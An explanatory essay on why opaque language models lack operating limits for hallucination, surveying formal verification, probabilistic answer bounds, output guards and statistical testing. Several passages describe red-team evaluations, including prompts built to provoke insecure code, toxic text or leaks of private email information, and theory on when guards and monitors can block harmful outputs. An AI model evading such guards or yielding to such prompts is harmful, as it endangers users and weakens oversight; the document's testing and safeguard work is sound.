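# Why opaque language models are hard to give operating limits, and what this means for hallucination in high-stakes use

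## What an operating limit is, and why opacity stands in its way

An operating limit states the conditions under which a system can be used and sets a bound on how often it fails under them. Engineers set such limits for batteries, bridges and processors, and buyers rely on them without knowing much about what happens inside. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such limits. They answer questions on almost any subject in fluent prose, but some of the answers are false, and these often read just like the true ones. A hospital or law firm that wants to use a model therefore needs to know which questions its staff can rely on it to answer, and how often those answers will still be wrong.

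The maximum clock speed of a processor chip is an example of a satisfactory operating limit. The clock sets the pace of computation, and electrical signals must travel through the circuits and settle between ticks. If the clock runs too fast, the next tick comes before the signals have settled, and the chip computes with a wrong value. Manufacturers therefore cap the clock speed below the point of failure, leaving a margin called the guard band for ageing and other variation, as Lanzieri, Kral and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ageing Monitoring for Commercial Microcontrollers Based on Timing Windows*. Heat uses up part of that margin because it weakens the current through the transistors, which slows the signals. When Lanzieri and colleagues heated eight microcontrollers, the highest error-free speed fell by around 2% for every 10 °C.

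Cirilo do Nascimento, Georgiou and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the effects of reducing voltage margins for energy-efficient operation of MPSoCs*, deliberately ran a commercial chip beyond its rated limits. Its datasheet rates the computing cores for up to 87 MHz at 1.0 volt and 170 MHz at 1.2 volts. The researchers had a core generate long sequences of pseudorandom numbers, in which one error makes every later number wrong, and compared the last number with the known correct one. They raised the clock speed in steps of 2 MHz until the chip stopped responding, and ran 678,440 tests. Apart from a few outliers, the failures fell in a narrow band that began at at least twice the rated speed.

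The user of such a chip can check its speed, voltage and temperature before starting a job. A slower clock always gives the signals more time, so engineers can expect a chip that passes at one speed to pass at lower speeds too. They can therefore cover a whole range of operating conditions with a limited number of tests.

In a June 2025 column for Communications of the ACM, *In Large Language Models We Trust?*, the computer scientist Peter Denning wrote that engineers take great pains to learn a machine's "safe operating range," meaning when it behaves as expected and when it is likely to fail. Researchers had been unable to define such ranges for language models, and Denning thought it unlikely that anyone would find restrictions on prompts that guarantee answers free of falsehood. As a weaker alternative, Denning suggested that extensive testing could give each model a rated likelihood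 of error.

What would a limit for a language model say, if someone had one? Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, sketches one for a customer-support assistant. The operator accepts a given version only if, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure, for customers whose requests follow a described pattern. The figures are hypothetical, but the form is that of an operating limit. In the simplest case the failure probability is a weighted sum over all possible requests *x*:

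P(failure) = Σ P(*x*) · F(*x*)

Here P(*x*) is the share of requests that are *x*, and F(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. P(*x*) depends on the user, so the same model can have different failure probabilities for different users. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's questions resembled the first test and the rest resembled the second, the model would answer about 87% correctly. With the proportions reversed, it would answer about 59% correctly.

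### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The network combines each prompt with the weights in many successive layers, and the intermediate numbers it computes, called activations, differ each time.

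To write an answer, the software draws one token from the probabilities, a step known as sampling, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

P(t₁ … tₙ | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) · P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) · … · P(tₙ | prompt, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

Developers train the network in two stages. The first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text from a large collection of documents. The second, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Denning (2025), in *Forecasting*, describes one common method, in which people score many responses, a second model learns to predict the scores, and further training shifts the original model towards responses that would score well.

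The basic procedure for generating text does not check statements against the world, so true and false statements come from the same computation. ACM Queue's article *The Price of Intelligence* explains that a model may reproduce a fact in 99% of the answers that sampling could produce and miss it in the other 1%. Always choosing the most probable token removes the randomness, but the model may still recall the fact for 99% of the reasonable ways to ask and miss it for the rest, with no warning to the user.

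### Two kinds of hallucination

These errors are usually called hallucinations. A hallucination is a plausible statement by a model that is false or that its given source does not support. These two kinds of error call for different checks.

A statement may conflict with facts about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A more dangerous example, from ACM Queue, is the claim that insulin treats severe hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar), when insulin lowers blood sugar further. To catch such an error, someone must know the truth or look it up.

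A statement may also conflict with a source that the user has supplied, such as a contract to summarise. To check for this, the reader needs only the source. Kalai and colleagues call conflicts with the prompt intrinsic, and those with the training data or external reality extrinsic. In their example of an intrinsic conflict, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word has one.

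An output can contain one kind of error without the other. A summary can faithfully repeat a false claim from its source, or it can add a true fact that the source doesn't contain. A bound on one kind of error therefore doesn't bound the other.

### Two senses of opacity

People call language models opaque for two reasons. One is that companies withhold them. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models from three families and listed what the public knew about each. Meta had released the weights of its LLaMA models, along with their size, the amount of training text and the computation used. The largest LLaMA-2, for example, had 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. For OpenAI's GPT-4, all three figures were missing. Outsiders can send such a model questions and read the replies, but they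 cannot inspect the network.

The other reason is that nobody, not even the developer, can explain in terms people can check how the weights produce the outputs. Anyone with enough hardware can download a published model and follow every multiplication, and still not learn why it gives one date for a birthday and not another. Conventional software runs on rules that engineers can verify, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) points out, whereas a network's behaviour comes from what an optimisation procedure extracted from data, so there is no written rule about birthdays for a reviewer to look up.

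Publishing the weights removes the first obstacle but not the second. Outsiders had full access to the LLaMA models, for example, yet Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues still had to ask them questions to find out where they failed. From here on, "opacity" without qualification means the second sense. A company could choose to end its secrecy, but until it does, the secrecy makes matters worse by keeping independent researchers from trying to work out the mechanism.

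### The argument from opacity to missing limits

Put as a chain of premises, the case that opacity stands in the way of operating limits runs as follows.

1. An operating limit needs a region of use and a bound on failures inside that region.
2. The bound must come from mathematical proof, from an understanding of the mechanism, or from testing.
3. Opacity weakens proof and understanding, because both need an account of what the network computes and why.
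4. Testing must then carry most of the load, and a test result speaks directly only for questions like those in the test.
5. So users cannot tell in advance which confident answers fall outside the limit.

The first premise is little more than the definition. The second omits the option of putting a checker around the network and bounding the errors that get past it. ACM Queue lists tools that compare a model's claims with reliable sources. But the checker then needs its own bound, which has to come from one of the routes the second premise lists.

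Denning's *Forecasting* complicates the third premise because it stresses a different obstacle. Engineers validate a model by comparing its output with the correct output, but nobody has a precise definition of the correct output for conversations, summaries and essays. Denning traces this difficulty to the human activity the model imitates, not to the machine, so a fully transparent network would face it too. The objection is much weaker for questions that have a right answer, such as when a contract expires or what dose a label permits. These are also the questions on which high-stakes users most need a limit.

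The fourth premise would matter less if language models had something like a clock speed, a quantity that users can read beforehand and that makes failure steadily less likely as it falls. Task difficulty is the natural candidate. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested it on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text editing, grading each item by how hard people expect it to be. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but the models also failed on very easy items, and no LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the lowest difficulty level. The closest to a safe region was GPT-4's almost perfect record on easy science questions. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's are far more accurate, so the percentages are out of date.

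Newer evidence suggests that language models have no single dial that a tester can turn up to find their limits. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) comes close to repeating the chip experiment. It disturbs questions at rising levels and records where each model collapses. That point varied with the type of disturbance. The stronger models coped well with changes of surface wording, but every model collapsed under conflicting instructions. The models also reliably declined questions that left out essential information, yet tended to compute an answer when a question rested on an impossible premise. A tester who had tried only questions with missing information would have drawn the boundary in the wrong place.

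Recent studies count against two obvious ways for users to guess which answers are unsafe. The first is to ask the model how hard the task is. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of graduate economics exam problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. They could pick out the very hardest problems, but below that level their ratings barely tracked their own success. The second is to ask several models and trust them when they agree. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared 34 models on medical questions. More than half of the models made a high-risk error on each of the 15 riskiest questions, often giving the same wrong answer, and all 34 failed the one ranked riskiest. Agreement was therefore least informative on the questions where a clinician would most want to rely on it.

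Still, the fifth step does not follow strictly from the fourth, because someone might learn to predict failures without any account of the mechanism. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) turned that idea into a measurable version of Denning's range. It paired each of 41 models with an "assessor", a small program that reads only the question and estimates the chance that the model will answer it correctly. The user discards questions with a low estimated chance. The "predictably valid region" is the share of questions that remains when the error rate among them is kept under a chosen tolerance. On a large set of exam questions, the best pairs kept a good-sized region at a tolerance of 20%, but it shrank drastically at 10% and was close to nothing below 5%.

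Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, gave the predictor better inputs. They rated 16,108 questions on 18 scales of what each one demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, and estimated each model's ability on the same scales. If a question demands level 4 on a scale where the model reaches only level 2, the predictor forecasts that the model will fail. Forecasts based on these ratings outperformed the other predictors they tried, especially on unfamiliar kinds of task, and the researchers name safe operating areas as one application.

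Researchers have defined safe ranges for language models, so Denning's statement needs amending. But the PredictaBoard experiments did not produce a range of useful size at the error rates a hospital would accept. Those experiments used older models and assessors without access to activations, so they do not show how large the range could become.

### The rival reading: ordinary errors in hidden places

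The argument above concerns where false answers fall. People often confuse it with the stronger claim that models give false answers because nobody understands how they work. But Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations "need not be mysterious" and have ordinary statistical causes: some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn, and most tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. Their analysis does not depend on the network's architecture or on next-word prediction. If they are right, a model that we understood perfectly would still make up birthdays if it learned from the same text and the same tests. Similarly, an overclocked chip miscalculates even though engineers understand exactly why.

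On this reading, opacity only hides the errors. The five premises require nothing more, so someone can fully accept the statistical explanation and still hold that language models lack operating limits. A statistical account predicts how often a kind of error will occur across many questions, but not which patient's dosage the model will get wrong.

The stronger claim survives in a modified form, in which opacity might help errors persist even if it did not cause them. A chip designer who knows which circuit settles last can redesign it, but a developer who cannot find the part of a network that produces a false answer has to retrain the whole network without knowing whether that will fix the error. How much this matters depends on what researchers find inside the networks. If the activations behind a false answer differ reliably from those behind a true one, developers have been leaving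 removable errors in place because they could not read the activations. If there is no such difference, because the network never learned the fact and has nothing to mark the gap, then reading the network perfectly would not help, and the remedy lies in the training data, the grading or an outside source.

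## What mathematical proof can bound in a neural network

Mathematical proof is the only one of the three routes to an operating limit that can cover every input in a region, including untested ones. In formal verification, an engineer writes a property as an exact condition on a program's inputs and outputs. An algorithm then either proves that the property holds for every input in a stated region or finds an input that breaks it. Researchers have done this for small networks that steer machines. For language models, they have so far done it only for short answers and one prompt at a time. The properties they verified did not include truth, because nobody can write "this answer is true" as a condition on the answer alone.

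### Proofs about an aircraft-collision system

The best-known success concerns ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original rules filled a table of more than 2 gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace it in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to either side. Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out bad advice in situations that were not simulated.

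*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that covers those points too. Each network has 300 hidden units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once the algorithm has chosen one of these two cases for every unit, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. The algorithm searches for an input that violates the property. If it rules out every combination of cases, the property holds throughout the region.

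The researchers proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and the search timed out on the other four. For one network, the algorithm found an input on which the advice contradicted the original table. The implementation used rounded arithmetic, so the proofs carry a small risk of numerical error despite safeguards.

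In the worst case, a search over 300 two-way units must consider 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues state that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but every known method of finding one, or showing that none exists, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Their algorithm did far better than the worst case, because fixing about a tenth of the units often determined all the rest. Engineers may therefore still be able to prove a property of a particular large network, but they cannot count on it.

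A proof also covers only the property proved. Good advice at one moment does not guarantee that two aircraft stay apart, because the advice can change every second and the aircraft needs time to turn. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from near-collisions to see whether the networks could steer an aircraft into one. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows advice instantly and an intruder that flies straight, and still found collisions. With a narrower range of speeds for the aircraft under control, they proved that a version of the system that rounds its inputs is safe, which gives a full operating limit with a failure bound of zero.

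### Why the bounds loosen as networks grow

Exact search soon becomes impractical, so many verifiers compute a range that is certain to contain the output. A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, is enough to show the difficulty:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, tracks the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so it bounds each hidden unit between 0 and 1, and their sum, y, between 0 and 2. The true range of y is only 0 to 1, because h₁ is positive only when x₁ is larger and h₂ only when x₂ is larger, so they are never positive together. Interval arithmetic does not account for this because it tracks each unit's range separately. The computed range is sound, meaning that the true output never leaves it. But it is too wide to give an engineer a proof that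 y stays below 1.5, although y always does.

Treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases recovers the true range, but each split can double the work. Recognizing that the network computes the distance between x₁ and x₂ gives the exact bound with much less work. A verifier needs the weights but no explanation of them, so opacity doesn't rule out proof, as the ACAS Xu results confirm. But opacity does prevent engineers from using such shortcuts. If they knew what groups of units compute together, they could restore the dependencies that the ranges leave out.

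The overestimate grows with depth. Suppose two copies of this network, each with its own inputs, feed a third copy. The true output still lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic now gives each input of the third copy a range of 0 to 2, and its output a range of 0 to 4. After ten layers built this way, the computed upper bound is 1,024 for a number that never exceeds 1. Better methods track some of the dependencies between values and lose precision more slowly.

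Language models add attention layers, which are harder still. An attention layer gives each token a relevance score *s* and then mixes information from the tokens in these proportions:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)

Every proportion depends on every score, but the verifier often has only a separate range for each score. In *Vertex-Softmax*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found a fast way to compute the exact worst case from such ranges, and proved that no sound method using the ranges alone can do better. They then tried to prove that small changes to the input could not change the outcome of artificially generated attention problems. The method succeeded in 18% of trials with 4 tokens, 5% with 8, under 1% with 16 and none with 32 or more.

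Looser bounds explain only a small part of that decline. The researchers measured a margin that must stay above zero for the outcome to hold. The strongest attack they tried left an average margin of about 0.25 with 4 tokens but only about 0.01 with 128, so the outcomes became less secure. The proven lower bound was about 0.46 below the attack's result with 4 tokens and 0.54 below it with 128, so the bounds were already loose with 4 tokens and loosened slowly as tokens were added. Their trained models were small image classifiers with a single attention block, whereas a large language model has dozens of blocks and may read many thousands of tokens.

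### Denning's argument from continuity

In a column for Communications of the ACM, Denning offers a more general reason why networks might be dependable in engineering but not in language. Denning argues that networks are reliable when they learn continuous, bounded functions, which describe many natural processes, and fragile when they learn from text. A function is continuous if a small enough change in input produces only a small change in output, and bounded if its values stay within fixed limits. The argument rests on an approximation theorem. In Denning's account, the theorem guarantees an error bound E for every permitted input, including inputs that were not in the training data, and E shrinks as the network and the training set grow.

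In its standard form, the universal approximation theorem guarantees that for any continuous function *f* on a closed and bounded region, and any E above zero, some network N exists with |N(x) − f(x)| < E throughout the region. This describes what networks can represent. The theorem doesn't involve training data or guarantee that training will find N. A trained network can match every training example and still be far off on inputs between them.

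A bound like Denning's does follow from stronger assumptions. Suppose that neither *f* nor N changes by more than L per unit of distance, that every input x lies within distance d of some training example p, and that the network's error on the examples is at most e. Then:

|N(x) − f(x)| ≤ |N(x) − N(p)| + |N(p) − f(p)| + |f(p) − f(x)| ≤ 2Ld + e

To use this bound, engineers must verify L for the network, know L for the real process and collect enough examples to make d small. Collecting enough examples is hard on its own, because a grid with 100 values for each of ACAS Xu's five inputs has 10 billion points. The ACAS Xu networks are close to Denning's favourable case, with a few bounded physical inputs and numerical scores as outputs, yet one of them still contradicted its table.

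The inequality also suggests that the size of L is a better dividing line than continuity. The standard equations of chaos are continuous, although Denning classes chaotic weather as discontinuous. Their L grows exponentially with the length of the forecast, until the bound is useless. In language, the right answer can change completely between neighbouring inputs. Inserting "not" may reverse it, and one person's birthday can't be inferred from another's. Denning is therefore right that examples constrain a physical model far more than a language model, although the theorem doesn't establish this.

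Denning also calls hallucination inevitable because a language model feeds each word it produces back into the network, which amplifies errors. Feedback can make an error worse, but a model can also make errors without it, such as answering a yes-or-no question wrongly with its first token.

### What changes when the input is text

Verifiers of image classifiers usually take one picture and prove something about all pictures whose pixels differ from it very slightly. Prompts have no natural equivalent of these small differences, since changing one token can turn 5 mg into 50 mg. A verifier can instead consider small shifts in the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, but almost none of the shifted points correspond to text. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) also considers training a network to keep L small everywhere. It argues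 that the resulting bounds get looser with each layer, and that the constraint stops attention from focusing sharply on the tokens that matter.

The other option is to cover every prompt up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. Agarwal and colleagues point out that any sound method that can only query the model must try all of them in the worst case. This is feasible only if the set of prompts has a tight structure. For example, a fixed form with 1,000 drug names and 20 age bands allows only 20,000 prompts, which a computer can check one by one.

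The ACAS Xu properties refer only to numbers that enter and leave the network, but whether a sentence is true depends on facts outside the sentence. "The contract ends on 31 March" is true of some contracts and false of others. To check truth, a verifier needs a reference, such as the contract itself or a drug database, and a program that decides whether a freely worded answer agrees with it. Engineers can write such a program for dates and doses, but not for the summaries and essays that, as Denning noted, lack a precisely defined correct output. Even with such a program, a proof shows only that the answers agree with the reference, which may contain mistakes.

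### Bounding the answers to one prompt

Recent methods consider a single prompt instead of all prompts. They bound the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer to it, with "acceptable" defined by the user. This is feasible because only a few tokens are likely at most steps. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) report in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* that the three most likely tokens account for 90% of the probability on average in Google's Gemma model. They built a tree of the likely continuations up to a fixed length and calculated exact probabilities within it.

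Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also account for the continuations that the search leaves out. Their method runs as follows.

1. The user supplies a prompt and a checker, a program that reads a complete answer and always gives it the same verdict, pass or fail. The probability P that the model's answer passes could at first be anything from 0 to 1.
2. One run of the network gives the probability of every possible first token, and each token starts a branch.
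3. The algorithm picks the most probable unresolved branch. If the answer is unfinished, it runs the network again to extend it, and if the answer is complete, it applies the checker.
4. The lower bound on P is the total probability of the answers that have passed. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that have failed.
5. The search ends when every unresolved branch has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or when the computing budget runs out.

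The bounds are valid whenever the search stops, because the probabilities of the passed, failed and unresolved branches always add up to 1. In the researchers' worked example, a user asks for a command that lists all files, and the checker fails any answer containing a deletion command or two other dangerous strings. After eight runs of the network, three harmless answers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10 have passed, and one deletion command with a probability of 0.09 has failed. P therefore lies between 0.58 and 0.91. The gap of 0.33 is the total probability of the unresolved branches.

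In the November 2026 revision of the paper, Wadhwa and colleagues tested five openly available models with 4 to 70 billion weights. The checkers looked for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text. For each property, the researchers used 300 prompts, each combining an ordinary benchmark request with instructions designed to provoke bad behaviour. They called a prompt risky if they could prove that the probability of a failing answer was above 10%, and safe if they could prove that it was at most 10%.

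| Model | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

On toxic text, the method proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a comparison method that drew random answers and added up their probabilities. The method took about two minutes per prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful answers, so it can prove that a prompt is unsafe but not that it is safe.

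These proofs cover models of useful size, but they are still far from giving a hospital an operating limit. Even with answers capped at 32 tokens, the method left 40% to 54% of the insecure-code prompts undecided. Longer answers are much harder, because a search that kept 99% of the probability at each token would cover about 72% after 32 tokens but less than 1% after 500. For two models that reason in writing before they answer, the researchers sampled the reasoning and bounded only the final answer. The method also needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which companies that sell access to closed models generally withhold.

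In the earlier failure formula, the method bounds F(*x*), now meaning the probability of failure on one request *x*. It doesn't bound how often users send that request. Sampling prompts from a population extends the guarantee to the population, but only statistically. The small structured form wouldn't need sampling, because all 20,000 of its possible prompts could be run. Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes by running 32 at once, and at that speed the whole form would take little more than a day. If the answers were short and a trusted table listed the correct ones, a hospital could obtain a proven bound for every prompt, although some bounds might be too loose to use.

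### When an exact checker can exist

All of this assumes that someone can write the checker. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, technical report, November 2026) establishes when a perfect one is possible. A guard is a program that reads each output and either blocks it or lets it through, and a policy is the set of forbidden outputs. An exact guard blocks every forbidden output and no others. If the model can produce every finite string, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given string is forbidden.

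An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. Conversely, an exact guard decides the policy, because it correctly classifies everything the model can produce, which here means every string. If the policy is undecidable, every guard misclassifies infinitely many outputs. A ban on false statements of arithmetic is undecidable, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no algorithm can separate all true statements about adding and multiplying whole numbers from all false ones.

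Many guarantees are still possible. For example, a rule that forbids any dose not listed in a fixed table is decidable if the answer comes in a fixed format. Real models also have a maximum output length, so they have finitely many possible outputs, and a list giving the correct verdict for each one would enforce a policy exactly. But no general procedure can produce that list for an undecidable policy.

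The theorem also does not set a minimum hallucination rate, because it counts strings regardless of how often a model produces them. For any distribution of outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for nearly all the probability. A guard that passes only the permitted strings in that set never lets a forbidden output through and rarely blocks a permitted one. An operating limit requires only a low failure rate in stated conditions, so undecidability does not rule one out.

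Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can exactly enforce a ban on a specified set of harmful actions if it sees every action and can stop it in time. Hospital software could therefore refuse every order above a drug's maximum dose, whatever the model wrote to justify it, but it would still let through a wrong dose below the maximum.

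## What testing can bound without looking inside

Where proof is not possible, a hospital can still ask a model sample questions and count the wrong answers. This test bounds the share of the model's answers that are wrong, even if the hospital can reach the model only over the internet. It does not identify which answers outside the test are wrong, and the bound depends on assumptions about how the tester chose the questions and marked the answers.

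### How many clean trials a limit needs

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of questions. It gets one randomly drawn question right with probability 1 − *p*, and it gets *n* independent questions all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To turn a clean test into a limit at 95% confidence, the tester finds the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

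The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. The 95% is a property of the procedure. If the true failure rate is above the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests will find no failures. The customer-support limit Zhao sketched, under 2.5% serious failures, would require 119 conversations without a serious failure. Testing for stricter limits quickly becomes expensive, especially if a person has to check the answers.

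| Limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Checking time at one answer a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 working years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 25,000 working years |

Aviation requires the level in the last row for its most critical functions, but each trial there is an hour or more of flight rather than a single question. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running ten copies at once would wait about 114,000 years for the first failure. The wait is shorter if the system receives few inputs in service and testers can run them quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, it is about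 16 months. Many uses of language models are closer to this case than to flight control. But Butler and Finelli point out that someone must judge each answer, which often takes longer than producing it.

Many published test suites are far too short to detect rare failures reliably. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000 would pass a suite without a single failure. On StrongREJECT, a suite of 313 requests that a model ought to refuse, it would pass 73% of the time. Kaur calls this false certification. The model would still pass the largest of the eight suites reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time. The suites are much better at detecting common failures. A model that fails 1 time in 100 would pass AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, only 0.5% of the time.

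A run of 520 prompts with no failures therefore supports an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about 1 in 174. A developer could publish that figure instead of reporting that no failures occurred. Comparing two models takes more data. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% failure rate.

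When a test does contain failures, testers can use the Clopper–Pearson interval. For *x* failures in *n* trials, its upper limit *u* is the failure rate at which *x* or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, k) · uᵏ · (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, …, x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* trials fail. With *x* = 0 the equation reduces to the earlier one. Establishing a limit of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if none fails, 4,700 if one fails and 6,300 if two fail. The tester must fix the number of trials in advance, because adding questions until the results meet the limit gives a bad model extra chances to pass.

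To get a lower limit as well, the tester allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. Kaur applies this to a disclosure about Anthropic's Claude 2, which gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. Simpler formulas based on the normal curve are unreliable when the rate is near zero, so *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for testing automated control policies, avoids them. After a test with no failures, the most common of these formulas gives an interval of zero width, as if the test had proved that the system never fails.

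### Levy and Perl's two-stage certificate

After this arithmetic, someone still has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want to separate that decision from the measurement. First, a public authority sets an operating limit, which consists of an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of inputs, ε, over which it applies. Levy and Perl compare this to setting a speed limit, which allows some accidents in return for mobility. Then a statistical tool computes an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is no higher than δ. The tool doesn't need access to the weights, so an outside body can repeat the test.

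The proposed tools, RoMA and gRoMA, measure how easily small disturbances change a classifier's decision. RoMA makes many slightly disturbed copies of one input, such as a photograph, and records the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong label for each copy. It then fits a normal curve to these numbers and uses it to estimate how often confidence in a wrong label would exceed a set threshold. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average.

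Levy and Perl's case study examines the vision system of an automatic emergency brake, which must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They set δ at one in a billion per hour and divide it among the three disturbances according to how often each occurs. The study illustrates the procedure but includes no measured failure rate, and they leave certifying a real system to future work.

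The one-in-a-billion figure also looks too small for the paper's own method to establish. Hoeffding's inequality requires ln(1/α) / (2t²) samples for a margin of *t* at confidence 1 − α. At 99% confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. The zero-failure formula requires 4.6 billion trials without a failure for the same limit.

Language models pose a more basic difficulty, because an answer can be robust and still false. gRoMA starts only from inputs that the classifier already labels correctly, then checks whether the label stays the same. If a language model gives the same wrong dose however a nurse words the question, its answer is stable, but the procedure would leave that question out because the first answer was wrong. A classifier also picks from a fixed list of labels and attaches a confidence to each, whereas there is no such list of possible sentences.

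The formal guarantee also depends on the confidence scores following a normal curve, and Levy and Perl report that they often do not when random typing errors disturb a text. The estimates were still within 0.2 percentage points of an exact count. They suggest changing the range of disturbances until the scores fit the curve, for example by substituting words of similar meaning. But a limit obtained this way covers only the disturbances that suit the method, and real users will still make typing errors.

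The two-stage structure doesn't depend on these tools. An authority could fix δ and describe the permitted questions, and a tester could then draw questions at random, have the answers checked and compute a Clopper–Pearson limit. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for the sampling step. The tester describes the possible prompts as a graph, for example with diseases as points and the relations between them as links, and sets the probability of each part. The program picks random parts of the graph and turns them into prompts using templates. The draws are independent, as the Clopper–Pearson limit requires.

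In one example, Qwen-VL, a model that reads images and text, was given prompts about right turns in rainy weather. Its driving advice had at least a 90% chance of being incorrect or unsafe. Chaudhary and colleagues also combined random prompts with BEAVER, the method described earlier for bounding the answers to a single prompt. They found with 95% confidence that a small Qwen3 model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information when given prompts designed to extract it. Enough trials without failures would give upper limits on the chance of failure in the same way. These limits hold for the distribution of prompts the tester specified, which may differ from what users ask.

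### Where the assumptions break

Because of that difference, a clean test alone implies no limit on the failure rate in use. Suppose all of a model's failures fall on one kind of question. As Kaur shows, that kind can be almost absent from the test and still make up nearly all of real use. To set a limit, a hospital also needs to know something about how the questions in use differ from those in the test. If no kind of question is more than *w* times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most *w* times the test limit. With *w* = 5, a clean test of 3,000 questions supports a limit of 0.5% instead of 0.1%.

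*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether confidence thresholds set on one kind of question held on another. The researchers used school science questions to set a threshold for each of five small models, aiming for no more than 20% of the answers above it to be wrong. They then applied the thresholds to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Every model exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

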